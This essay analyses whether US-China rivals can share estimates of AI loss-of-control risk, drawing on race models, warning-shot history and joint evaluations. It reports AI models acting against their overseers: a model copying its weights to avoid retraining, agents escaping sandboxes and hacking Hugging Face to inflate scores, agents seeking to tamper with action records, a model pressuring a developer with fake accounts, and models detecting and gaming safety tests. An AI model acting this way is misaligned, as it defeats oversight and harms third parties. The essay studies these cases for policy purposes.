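In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, when led to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it, tried to steal and back up its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* lists this among several early signs of trouble. Worried readers took it as evidence that models will resist correction. Others pointed out that the behavior was rare and occurred in contrived laboratory scenarios, and that the model might have been playing a role. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement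 to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the world's response to such findings as "a collective shrug".

Two cases in the spring of 2026 were harder to dismiss as the result of a contrived script. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it connected to an outside server without permission, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. A researcher learned of the escape from an email the model sent.

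Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public, but Beijing does not regard the company as a neutral witness. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* recounts that in August a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster accused Anthropic of passing off commercial competition as a safety issue. The channel asked instead for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept". That may have been a debating point, but such a definition would help, because two sides that had agreed in advance on what counts as an escape would be more likely to give it the same ratio.

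The Alibaba finding ought to carry more weight in China than anything from Anthropic, because Chinese developers were reporting on a Chinese model. The same goes for a recent paper in which researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, including its founder, warn that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". An American firm, Frontier Security, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sandbox. Thorbecke cites this as proof that escapes aren't only an American problem, but a reader in Beijing could discount it because a rival ran the test.

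The largest demonstration so far is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on a test of hacking skill, and some of the tasks were impossible as set. The agents found a flaw in the one service they could reach, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find material that would raise their scores. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful systems if nobody could contain this one.

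Among the unworried, O'Brien (2026) argued in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that such breakouts reveal flawed tests, not rogue models. Others called the episode a marketing stunt, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face having reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives a better reply, which is that Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused training afterwards, and a company would hardly invent an incident that disrupted its work so much. The same blog criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for finding the small amount of damage reassuring, comparing this to feeling better about a cancer diagnosis because the first symptom is a mild cough.

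Some people who worried about losing control also urged restraint. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suspected that some of the models had never had any alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. If so, the incident couldn't show that such training fails, and people who claimed it did might look foolish later. Others would then discount their next demonstration.

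Chinese institutions did not speak with one voice. *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, stressed that no human had told the agents to attack, and wrote that AI safety research could no longer avoid the question of how to detect and stop such behaviour. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence and called for hard limits on their running time, computing power and network access. 环球时报's *前所未有的人工智能失控事故！中方救场* (2026), an article from *Global Times*, told it as a story of American AI running wild and a Chinese model coming to the rescue, and accused OpenAI of using its own accident as advertising. (Hugging Face did use a Chinese model, but mainly to work out afterwards what had happened.)

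The *Global Times* reading is the most worrying of these for anyone who hopes accidents will slow the race, because it makes American AI seem more dangerous and leaves Chinese AI looking safe. In the earlier example where each side trusts only its own engineers, joining a race was better than sitting it out by 2.35. If an accident raises a side's estimate of its rival's risk from 40% to 60%, that advantage grows to 3.15. Tan also concludes that a warning shot speeds up the race when each side believes its own system is safer. To persuade both sides, a demonstration would therefore need to involve both sides' models, or a fault that both sides recognize in their own.

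Even so, Beijing has shown some signs of movement. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were warning about. In a new AI safety framework released in September, China warned of a "self-accelerating trend" and called for vigilance about the possibility that this trend could exceed human control. It is unclear how much of this is due to the July incident. ChinaTalk judges that Beijing understands the threat but does not yet see it as urgent.

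OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what happened, because the laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Several experts at first found the severity hard to judge because many details were missing. On August 26, two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation that provided better evidence, along with a Chinese translation. Their report is a good model for a public signal, but it came six weeks after the attack, when *Global Times* had already given its readers its own interpretation.

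### What warning events have led to

Many people who work on AI policy expect a serious accident to lead governments to cooperate. The Option Space, a publication on the geopolitics of AI, tested this against four well-known cases.

| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews | Almost no radiation escaped, and the failures looked like America's to fix |
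| Chernobyl reactor disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and both blocs already belonged to the UN's nuclear agency |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eleven years of scientific argument, a UN body ready to act, and profitable substitutes |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without the United States and with no power of enforcement | A disputed origin and rivalry between governments |

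The study concludes that a warning is more likely to produce an agreement when there is an institution the parties already trust, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and a remedy is ready to use. Severity alone does not seem to be enough. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

Four famous cases can't establish a rule, and The Option Space calls its conditions a rough map. What the agreements did also makes the cases less encouraging. The Chernobyl conventions committed governments to warn each other of accidents and to help afterwards, but did not limit reactors. Of the four, only the ozone treaty phased out the dangerous thing itself, and by then the chemical company DuPont had alternatives it could sell at a profit. In terms of the race game, the prize for carrying on had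 shrunk, whereas nobody has a safe substitute for winning the AI race.

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that some experts had thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act, and asked whether the July incident was that event. The comparison fits, though perhaps not in the way those experts hoped. The incident did limited damage to a few companies, no trusted international body existed to take it up, and it has produced no treaty. But Three Mile Island did have a delayed effect. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and after Chernobyl that institute became the model for a worldwide association.

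An AI counterpart to the first Chernobyl convention may already exist. Thorbecke writes that the Trump-Xi summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents. She doubts it will be enough, because Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair, and because a channel for reporting accidents is used only after one has happened.

### If the most dangerous system gives no warning

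All this assumes that a demonstration will happen. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the most dangerous system will not provide one, because an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any disaster that people survive will therefore come from a much weaker system, and they may draw the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the labs might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

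The warnings also need not get clearer over time. When models try a little harder or more competently to escape, it will seem like more of the same. Eighteen small, independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise A's estimate from 2% to just over the threshold, but only if A carefully counted each one instead of dismissing it.

A rare warning can be strong evidence of danger even though its absence is only weak evidence of safety. It is therefore consistent to treat both outcomes as compatible with danger, although a sceptic might object that this makes the argument impossible to refute. Suppose a visible warning has a 10% chance of occurring if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it is not. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises A's estimate from 2% to 17%, while the absence of a warning lowers B's only from 30% to 28%. *International Agreements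 to Limit Frontier AI* makes the related point that a quiet period under an agreement is little evidence of whether development without the agreement would be safe.

The best reply is that the claim about superintelligence is right, but warnings can still be useful. Astral Codex Ten expects that a true superintelligence would try to prevent any suitable warning, but that earlier failures will give people "a few extra chances along the way". The July incident partly supports both views. METR reports that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and none alerted a human. But investigators could still read enough of those records to find this out.

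## Could shared evaluations or joint research give both sides the same estimate?

Watching the same tests of the same AI systems might bring rivals' estimates of the danger closer together than argument has. But tests also show how capable a system is, and in one of the first formal models of an AI race, rivals can be safer when they know less about each other's capabilities.

### When knowing the rival makes a race more dangerous

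In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman give each team a capability, x, and let it choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for a safe win, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

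Suppose two teams are such bitter enemies that each considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If both know that one is ahead by 0.3, the leader has to keep its safety level down to 0.3, because at any higher level the other team could win by cutting its own safety. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If both know they are level, the chance is 100%, and if both know the leader is ahead by 1 or more, it is zero.

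Now suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The model then gives these results:

| What each team knows | Safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability, not even its own | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader's lead, up to 1 | 42% |

The result doesn't always hold, even in this model. If losing is only half as bad as a disaster and capabilities range from 0 to 1, teams that know each other's capabilities face a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 56% for teams that know only their own.

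Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the better performer always wins and let luck affect the result. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Two bitter enemies who know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/m or 1, whichever is lower.

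| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.25 wins | Chance of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 90% |

States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, the calming effect is stronger. Even so, at a decisiveness of 4, a known capability lead of 1 leaves about a 15% chance of disaster, because the trailing state cuts its safety to about a third and still wins by luck about a fifth of the time.

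It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology iterates on an existing one, as most new AI models do. But AI companies have repeatedly overtaken each other, and no lead has yet decided the race.

Knowing little about a rival can also be dangerous if it leads people to exaggerate the threat. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

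### Learning about the rival or about the danger

In both models, everyone knows exactly how a given level of safety translates into a chance of disaster. The warning is about revealing who is ahead, and it doesn't apply to evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

In the four-payoff game, a test that raised both sides' estimates of the odds of losing control from 5% to 20% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the test showed only that the two sides were level, their estimates would stay at 5%, and the result would push both to cut corners in a decisive race.

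Unfortunately, a test of whether an AI system could escape human control usually also measures how capable it is, because escaping from a sandbox takes skill at hacking. If the developer publishes the full record, a rival can see which training methods and tools got the system that far.

A trusted third party could test both sides' systems in private and publish only a verdict on the danger. Neither side would learn anything about the other's position, but each would have to accept a verdict based on evidence it could not inspect. Something like this has already happened between companies and their outside reviewers.

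### The same verdict for different reasons

METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports during 2026. It tended to accept the company's conclusions but reject the arguments for them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The company had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answers too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the company. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

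The October review dealt with misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read the report's internal version, where examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

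The reasons behind the two estimates matter because they determine how long the agreement lasts. Suppose two governments both put the risk from today's models at 1%, but one attributes the low risk to the developers' training methods and the other thinks the models are too weak to do much. A large jump in capability might leave the first government's estimate at 1% and raise the second's past the 10% threshold, so they would disagree just as the danger became serious.

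The word "low" also doesn't specify a probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mostly uses such terms, describing one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and another as "somewhat unlikely". If one government takes "low" to mean 2% and another takes it to mean 12%, they can endorse the same sentence even though their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Even an exact figure for July's models wouldn't be the q in the race game, because q applies to more advanced systems that nobody has built yet.

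In November METR published two more reviews, with much fuller access to Anthropic's data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The terms still allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

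Even with access to all the evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

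Anthropic's reason for the redactions is close to the worry in the 2016 model, since competitors would have learned how to go faster from the evidence about danger. But the result is of limited use to Beijing, because an official there would have to trust an American evaluator's reading of evidence that an American company had removed.

### Systems that suspect a test

Better access could solve the problem of withheld evidence, but a harder problem is that AI systems may behave differently because they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

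Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes it half the time. If a system passes, a government that thought it 30% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate to 18%. But if a dangerous system suspects it is being tested 96% of the time, and then behaves exactly as a safe one would, a pass should lower the estimate only to 29.6%. A failure also becomes much weaker evidence, because a dangerous system would fail almost as rarely as a safe one. For a government that started at 2%, a failure would now raise the estimate to only 2.7%, instead of 17%.

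This is close to the worst case. AISI's figure measures how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and a model can mention this without behaving differently.

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a mistaken idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong objective changed its score substantially, in opposite directions.

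Another model did behave differently when told it was in a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a correction developed for one model might be useless for the next.

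Anthropic and the UK's AISI, two friendly institutions, have already disagreed about how to interpret test results. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because training had improved or because the models had noticed the test.

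Those explanations have opposite implications for the risk estimate, and each party may have an interest in one of them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint about what Anthropic told Congress after Claude had hacked outsiders. According to the critic, the company said the incidents came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back, and Dario Amodei has agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Seismologists representing the United States and the Soviet Union, then enemies, had a similar argument in 1959 over the same set of explosions.

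Chinese models now have the same problem. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, tested whether they could tell that they were being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their awareness rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

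This is bad for testing but may help diplomacy. Both sides can find the fault in their own systems, and a lab in a third country has documented it, so neither government can easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by monitoring their systems in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But records of real use contain customers' data and trade secrets, so they are even harder to share with a rival than test results.

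### A yardstick for capability

If rivals can't share a measure of danger, they might at least share a measure of capability. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as the measure, The Next Web reported. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers take a passage the model has not seen and record the probability the model gives to each word that comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A lower perplexity means better predictions. The measure is attractive for a treaty because it is a single number that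 anyone with access to the model can recalculate.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A lab at the limit could keep training its model to be better at programming or hacking without improving its text prediction.

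These evaluations would be easier to game than most tests. Companies normally want high scores, which are hard to fake if the questions are secret. Under a limit, they would want their models to look less capable, and it is much easier to make a model bad at something than good at it.

A better yardstick might fix these faults, but the two sides could still disagree about the danger. Suppose capability rises in steps that both can count. A thinks each step adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing control, and B thinks each adds 6. B wants to stop before the second step, which would take its estimate to 12%. But A puts the danger there at 4% and would gain 0.60 by going on alone, so it would break that limit if it could. A stops wanting to break a limit only when its own estimate reaches 10%, at the fifth step, where B's estimate is 30%. The yardstick lets each side check whether the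 other is keeping to a limit, but the less worried side determines which limits will last, unless someone pays it to accept a lower one.

Publishing scores also shows who is ahead and by how much. In a highly decisive race between close rivals, this is the information most likely to make both cut corners. Labs can already mostly infer it from each other's products, so the extra harm may be small for released models, but it would be larger for unreleased ones.

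### Who would do the testing?

Government institutes have tested models jointly, though mainly with allies. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same month, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of institutes. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. These were mostly attempts to learn how to test together, and no institute tried to produce a common estimate of catastrophic risk.

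China was not a founding member of the network. The American institute's work on Chinese models looks more like a product comparison than shared evaluation. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that American AI dominates. The findings may well have been accurate, but a reader in Beijing had good reason to discount them.

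Access is unequal too. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so American officials can test them without asking. The leading American companies keep their weights secret, and Anthropic doesn't sell to companies based in China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei counts that policy among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. Chinese scientists would need special permission to run the same tests on the most capable American models. The joint nuclear experiment of 1988 avoided this problem because each country exploded a bomb and let the other measure the explosion with its own instruments.

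The incident channel from September's Trump-Xi summit is a more modest start. The two governments also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, and the Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail. Still, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship's stability last longer.

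The channel can work even though the two leaders' public statements about AI still differ, because either side can report that an agent attacked the wrong computer without giving a probability of losing control.

The channel could contribute more to a common estimate if the reports sent through it were detailed. A count of nine incidents means little by itself, but a scientist in another country could compare local results with a report of nine incidents in 43 runs, with the safeguards off and the internet on. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as an incident and report how many runs ended without one. They would also need to report promptly, because delays make it harder for either side to stop first.

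Chinese and Western scientists have already done some of the groundwork. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is close to the scientific definition that a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster asked for after the Hugging Face incident, but the scientists could not commit anyone to it.

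### Paying a laggard with knowledge

Joint research could go further than joint testing and could also change what the race is worth to each side. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology, with help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons, nine have done so.

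Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a leader and a laggard in AI could make a similar bargain. In their model, each state builds up ordinary AI knowledge through research, and any discovery might turn out to be the transformative one that ends the race. Research also causes accidents that harm both states.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

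In one example, a researching state pays 1 per period and has a 40% chance of a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Each state's research causes accidents that lose each side an average of 0.25 per period. Under the bargain, the laggard stops researching, which saves it the research spending and halves each side's expected accident losses from 0.50 to 0.25. The leader also becomes certain to win, so it no longer risks the loser's penalty of 4 per period for ever.

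Paying the laggard to stop racing wouldn't achieve the same thing. If it got a lump sum, it could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would pull further ahead each year until the laggard was no longer a threat, and then it would have no reason to pay. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

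In this example, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up. At a gap of three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary advances are so useful that a laggard would keep researching to get them even with no hope of winning. If these advances are much less useful, any sufficiently large lead prevents a race, sometimes because the laggard drops out, and if they are too useful, nothing prevents a race.

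AI seems to belong in the Goldilocks range or above it, because even weak models earn money and help armies. This complicates the American policy of restricting sales of advanced chips to keep China well behind. In the model, both sides keep racing despite a wide gap unless ordinary AI is worth little to the laggard, or the leader worries enough about the laggard's accidents to share knowledge.

Stafford and Trager show in two extensions that the bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring. Small-scale cheating by a laggard would do the leader little harm, and the leader would probably notice the people and equipment needed for a large secret programme.

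The main model assumes that both states have the same information about the risks, so it isn't designed for rivals who disagree. But its logic suggests that such rivals could still reach a deal if the leader is the more worried side, because that leader would gain more from preventing the laggard's accidents and would be willing to share more. By the same logic, if the United States is ahead and less worried than China, it would be less willing to share.

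The exchange might also narrow the disagreement. If the leader shared its tested designs and records of how earlier ones had failed, a laggard could learn about the dangers without racing towards them. Eric Xu of Huawei thought China might have to race towards the dangers to learn about them.

The bargain is seriously limited because the leader keeps going, so removing the laggard's project lowers the risk of losing control only if the two projects could fail for different reasons. Stafford and Trager count accidents during research as a danger, but in their model the transformative technology itself does what its owner wants.

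### What rivals could study together

Sharing research on safety, rather than on AI in general, might avoid strengthening a rival. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two bitter enemies who both know that one leads by 0.3 face a 70% chance of disaster. If joint research halved the speed that a team has to give up for safety, the leader could adopt twice as much safety without falling behind, and the chance would fall to 40%. But if the same research taught the laggard enough to halve the gap, the chance would go back up to 70%. If the teams were exactly equal, reducing the speed lost to safety wouldn't help at all, because each would still undercut the other on safety.

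The choice of topic therefore matters. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether working together on each kind of research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The two kinds that looked suitable were research on verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping an agreement, and work on shared protocols.

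Neither shared evaluations nor joint research would directly measure how likely a loss of control is. The research most relevant to that question is also harder to share. Experiments on whether models deceive their developers need access to the best models. Better methods for making a system follow instructions also make it more useful, commercially and militarily. Studying why models recognize tests may be one of the better compromises, since researchers could do much of it on published models. But a developer that knew exactly which cues reveal a test could train its systems to pass.

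The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, makes a similar argument. It points out that competing aircraft makers share safety information because a crash hurts all of them, and suggests that AI developers could do the same for research that gives nobody much of an advantage. Researchers from both American and Chinese institutions took part and agreed on what to study, though that is much easier than agreeing on what the studies will find.

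The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, comes closer to a common scientific assessment. Its first edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, including the United States and China. The experts agreed that the AI systems of the time were not capable of causing a loss of control, but they disagreed about how likely it was in the following years. Some thought it implausible and others thought it likely. The second edition, in February 2026, warned that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States had declined to back that edition, while China was among its supporters.

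A report like this gives governments common knowledge that experts disagree, but it doesn't raise anyone's estimate above the danger threshold. It could also include a single figure, perhaps the median estimate from a panel that both governments choose. The figure wouldn't have to be very accurate to be useful, because at some levels of danger a single published figure can sustain a joint pause where two private estimates could not.

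The difficulty is getting both governments to adopt the shared estimate. If each privately adjusted the figure slightly to reflect evidence it had not shared, neither would know the other's exact estimate, and they would lose the advantage of having a common one.

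## What happens if common knowledge never comes?

Rival governments may never agree on how likely they are to lose control of AI, or even find out what the other believes, but they will still have to act. Laboratory games offer some evidence of how people behave in a dangerous race. Several proposals for avoiding disaster are meant to work without a shared estimate of the danger, although each depends on some other shared belief.

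### How people play a race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and players who tied split the prize.

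Each Unsafe choice increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and choosing it half the time halved the risk.

The two researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Before the race, players had also chosen between gambles as a measure of their appetite for risk, but those choices did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

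The rules may partly explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. In the 60% version, the player can expect about 103, so the incentive to play Unsafe once is almost the same.

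The opponent's last choice mattered more. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would turn an even chance into 65%. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That effect was barely significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored first-round choices. A lead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

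This is hard to apply to states because each player's risk was private, so a reckless opponent could beat you but not destroy you. Everyone also knew the exact risk, so nobody could disagree about it. The finding about opponents is the most likely to carry over, because it fits what the four-payoff game predicts for a side that expects its rival to race. If it does, replacing a bold leader with a cautious one might slow a race less than letting each side see the other hold back.

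### A disaster at an unknown point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how groups try to avoid a shared disaster. Students in groups of ten could buy chips that stood for cuts in pollution. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to avoid a tipping point, each player lost €15. Before buying, players could propose a group total and pledge their own contributions.

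Most groups avoided the disaster when everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, but groups nearly always fell short when the number could be anything from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about how much money they would lose made little difference.

If the target is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the last player can spend €6 on 15 chips to avoid losing €15. This is like a stag hunt, because buying chips pays if the others buy theirs. But if the target might be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. Everyone would gain if all of them bought more, but each does better by leaving it to the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

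In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered once the range was narrow enough. By the same arithmetic, buying a €1 chip becomes profitable for the buyer when the range is less than about 16 chips wide.

These groups failed without any disagreement, since all ten players had the same information and knew that they did. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. Two governments could agree on a wide range for that level and still each take one more step, because one step adds only a little danger. A joint scientific report that gave only a wide range might therefore not help much.

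States have two advantages over the students. There are far fewer of them at the front of the AI race, so each bears more of the harm it causes. If two players shared the €2 benefit of a chip, each would get back the €1 the chip costs. States can also watch each other for years and punish cheating, while a laboratory game is over within hours. But most of the successful groups trusted strangers' pledges about a few euros, and rival governments have much less reason to trust each other with the future of their countries.

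### Threatening to wreck the rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a kind of deterrence that doesn't require rivals to agree on how dangerous AI is. They expect that if a state races for dominance, its rivals will disable its project. The rivals would start by spying and tampering with its training data, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and use missiles as a last resort. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

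A worried side can use this threat to stop an unworried one without changing its mind about the risk. Suppose again that A puts the odds of losing control at 2% and B puts them at 30%. A gains 0.80 by racing alone, but would lose 0.40 in wasted money and equipment if B wrecked its project. A would then hold back if it thought the chance of that was at least 67%. If a sabotage attempt works 80% of the time, A has to be about 83% sure that B would try.

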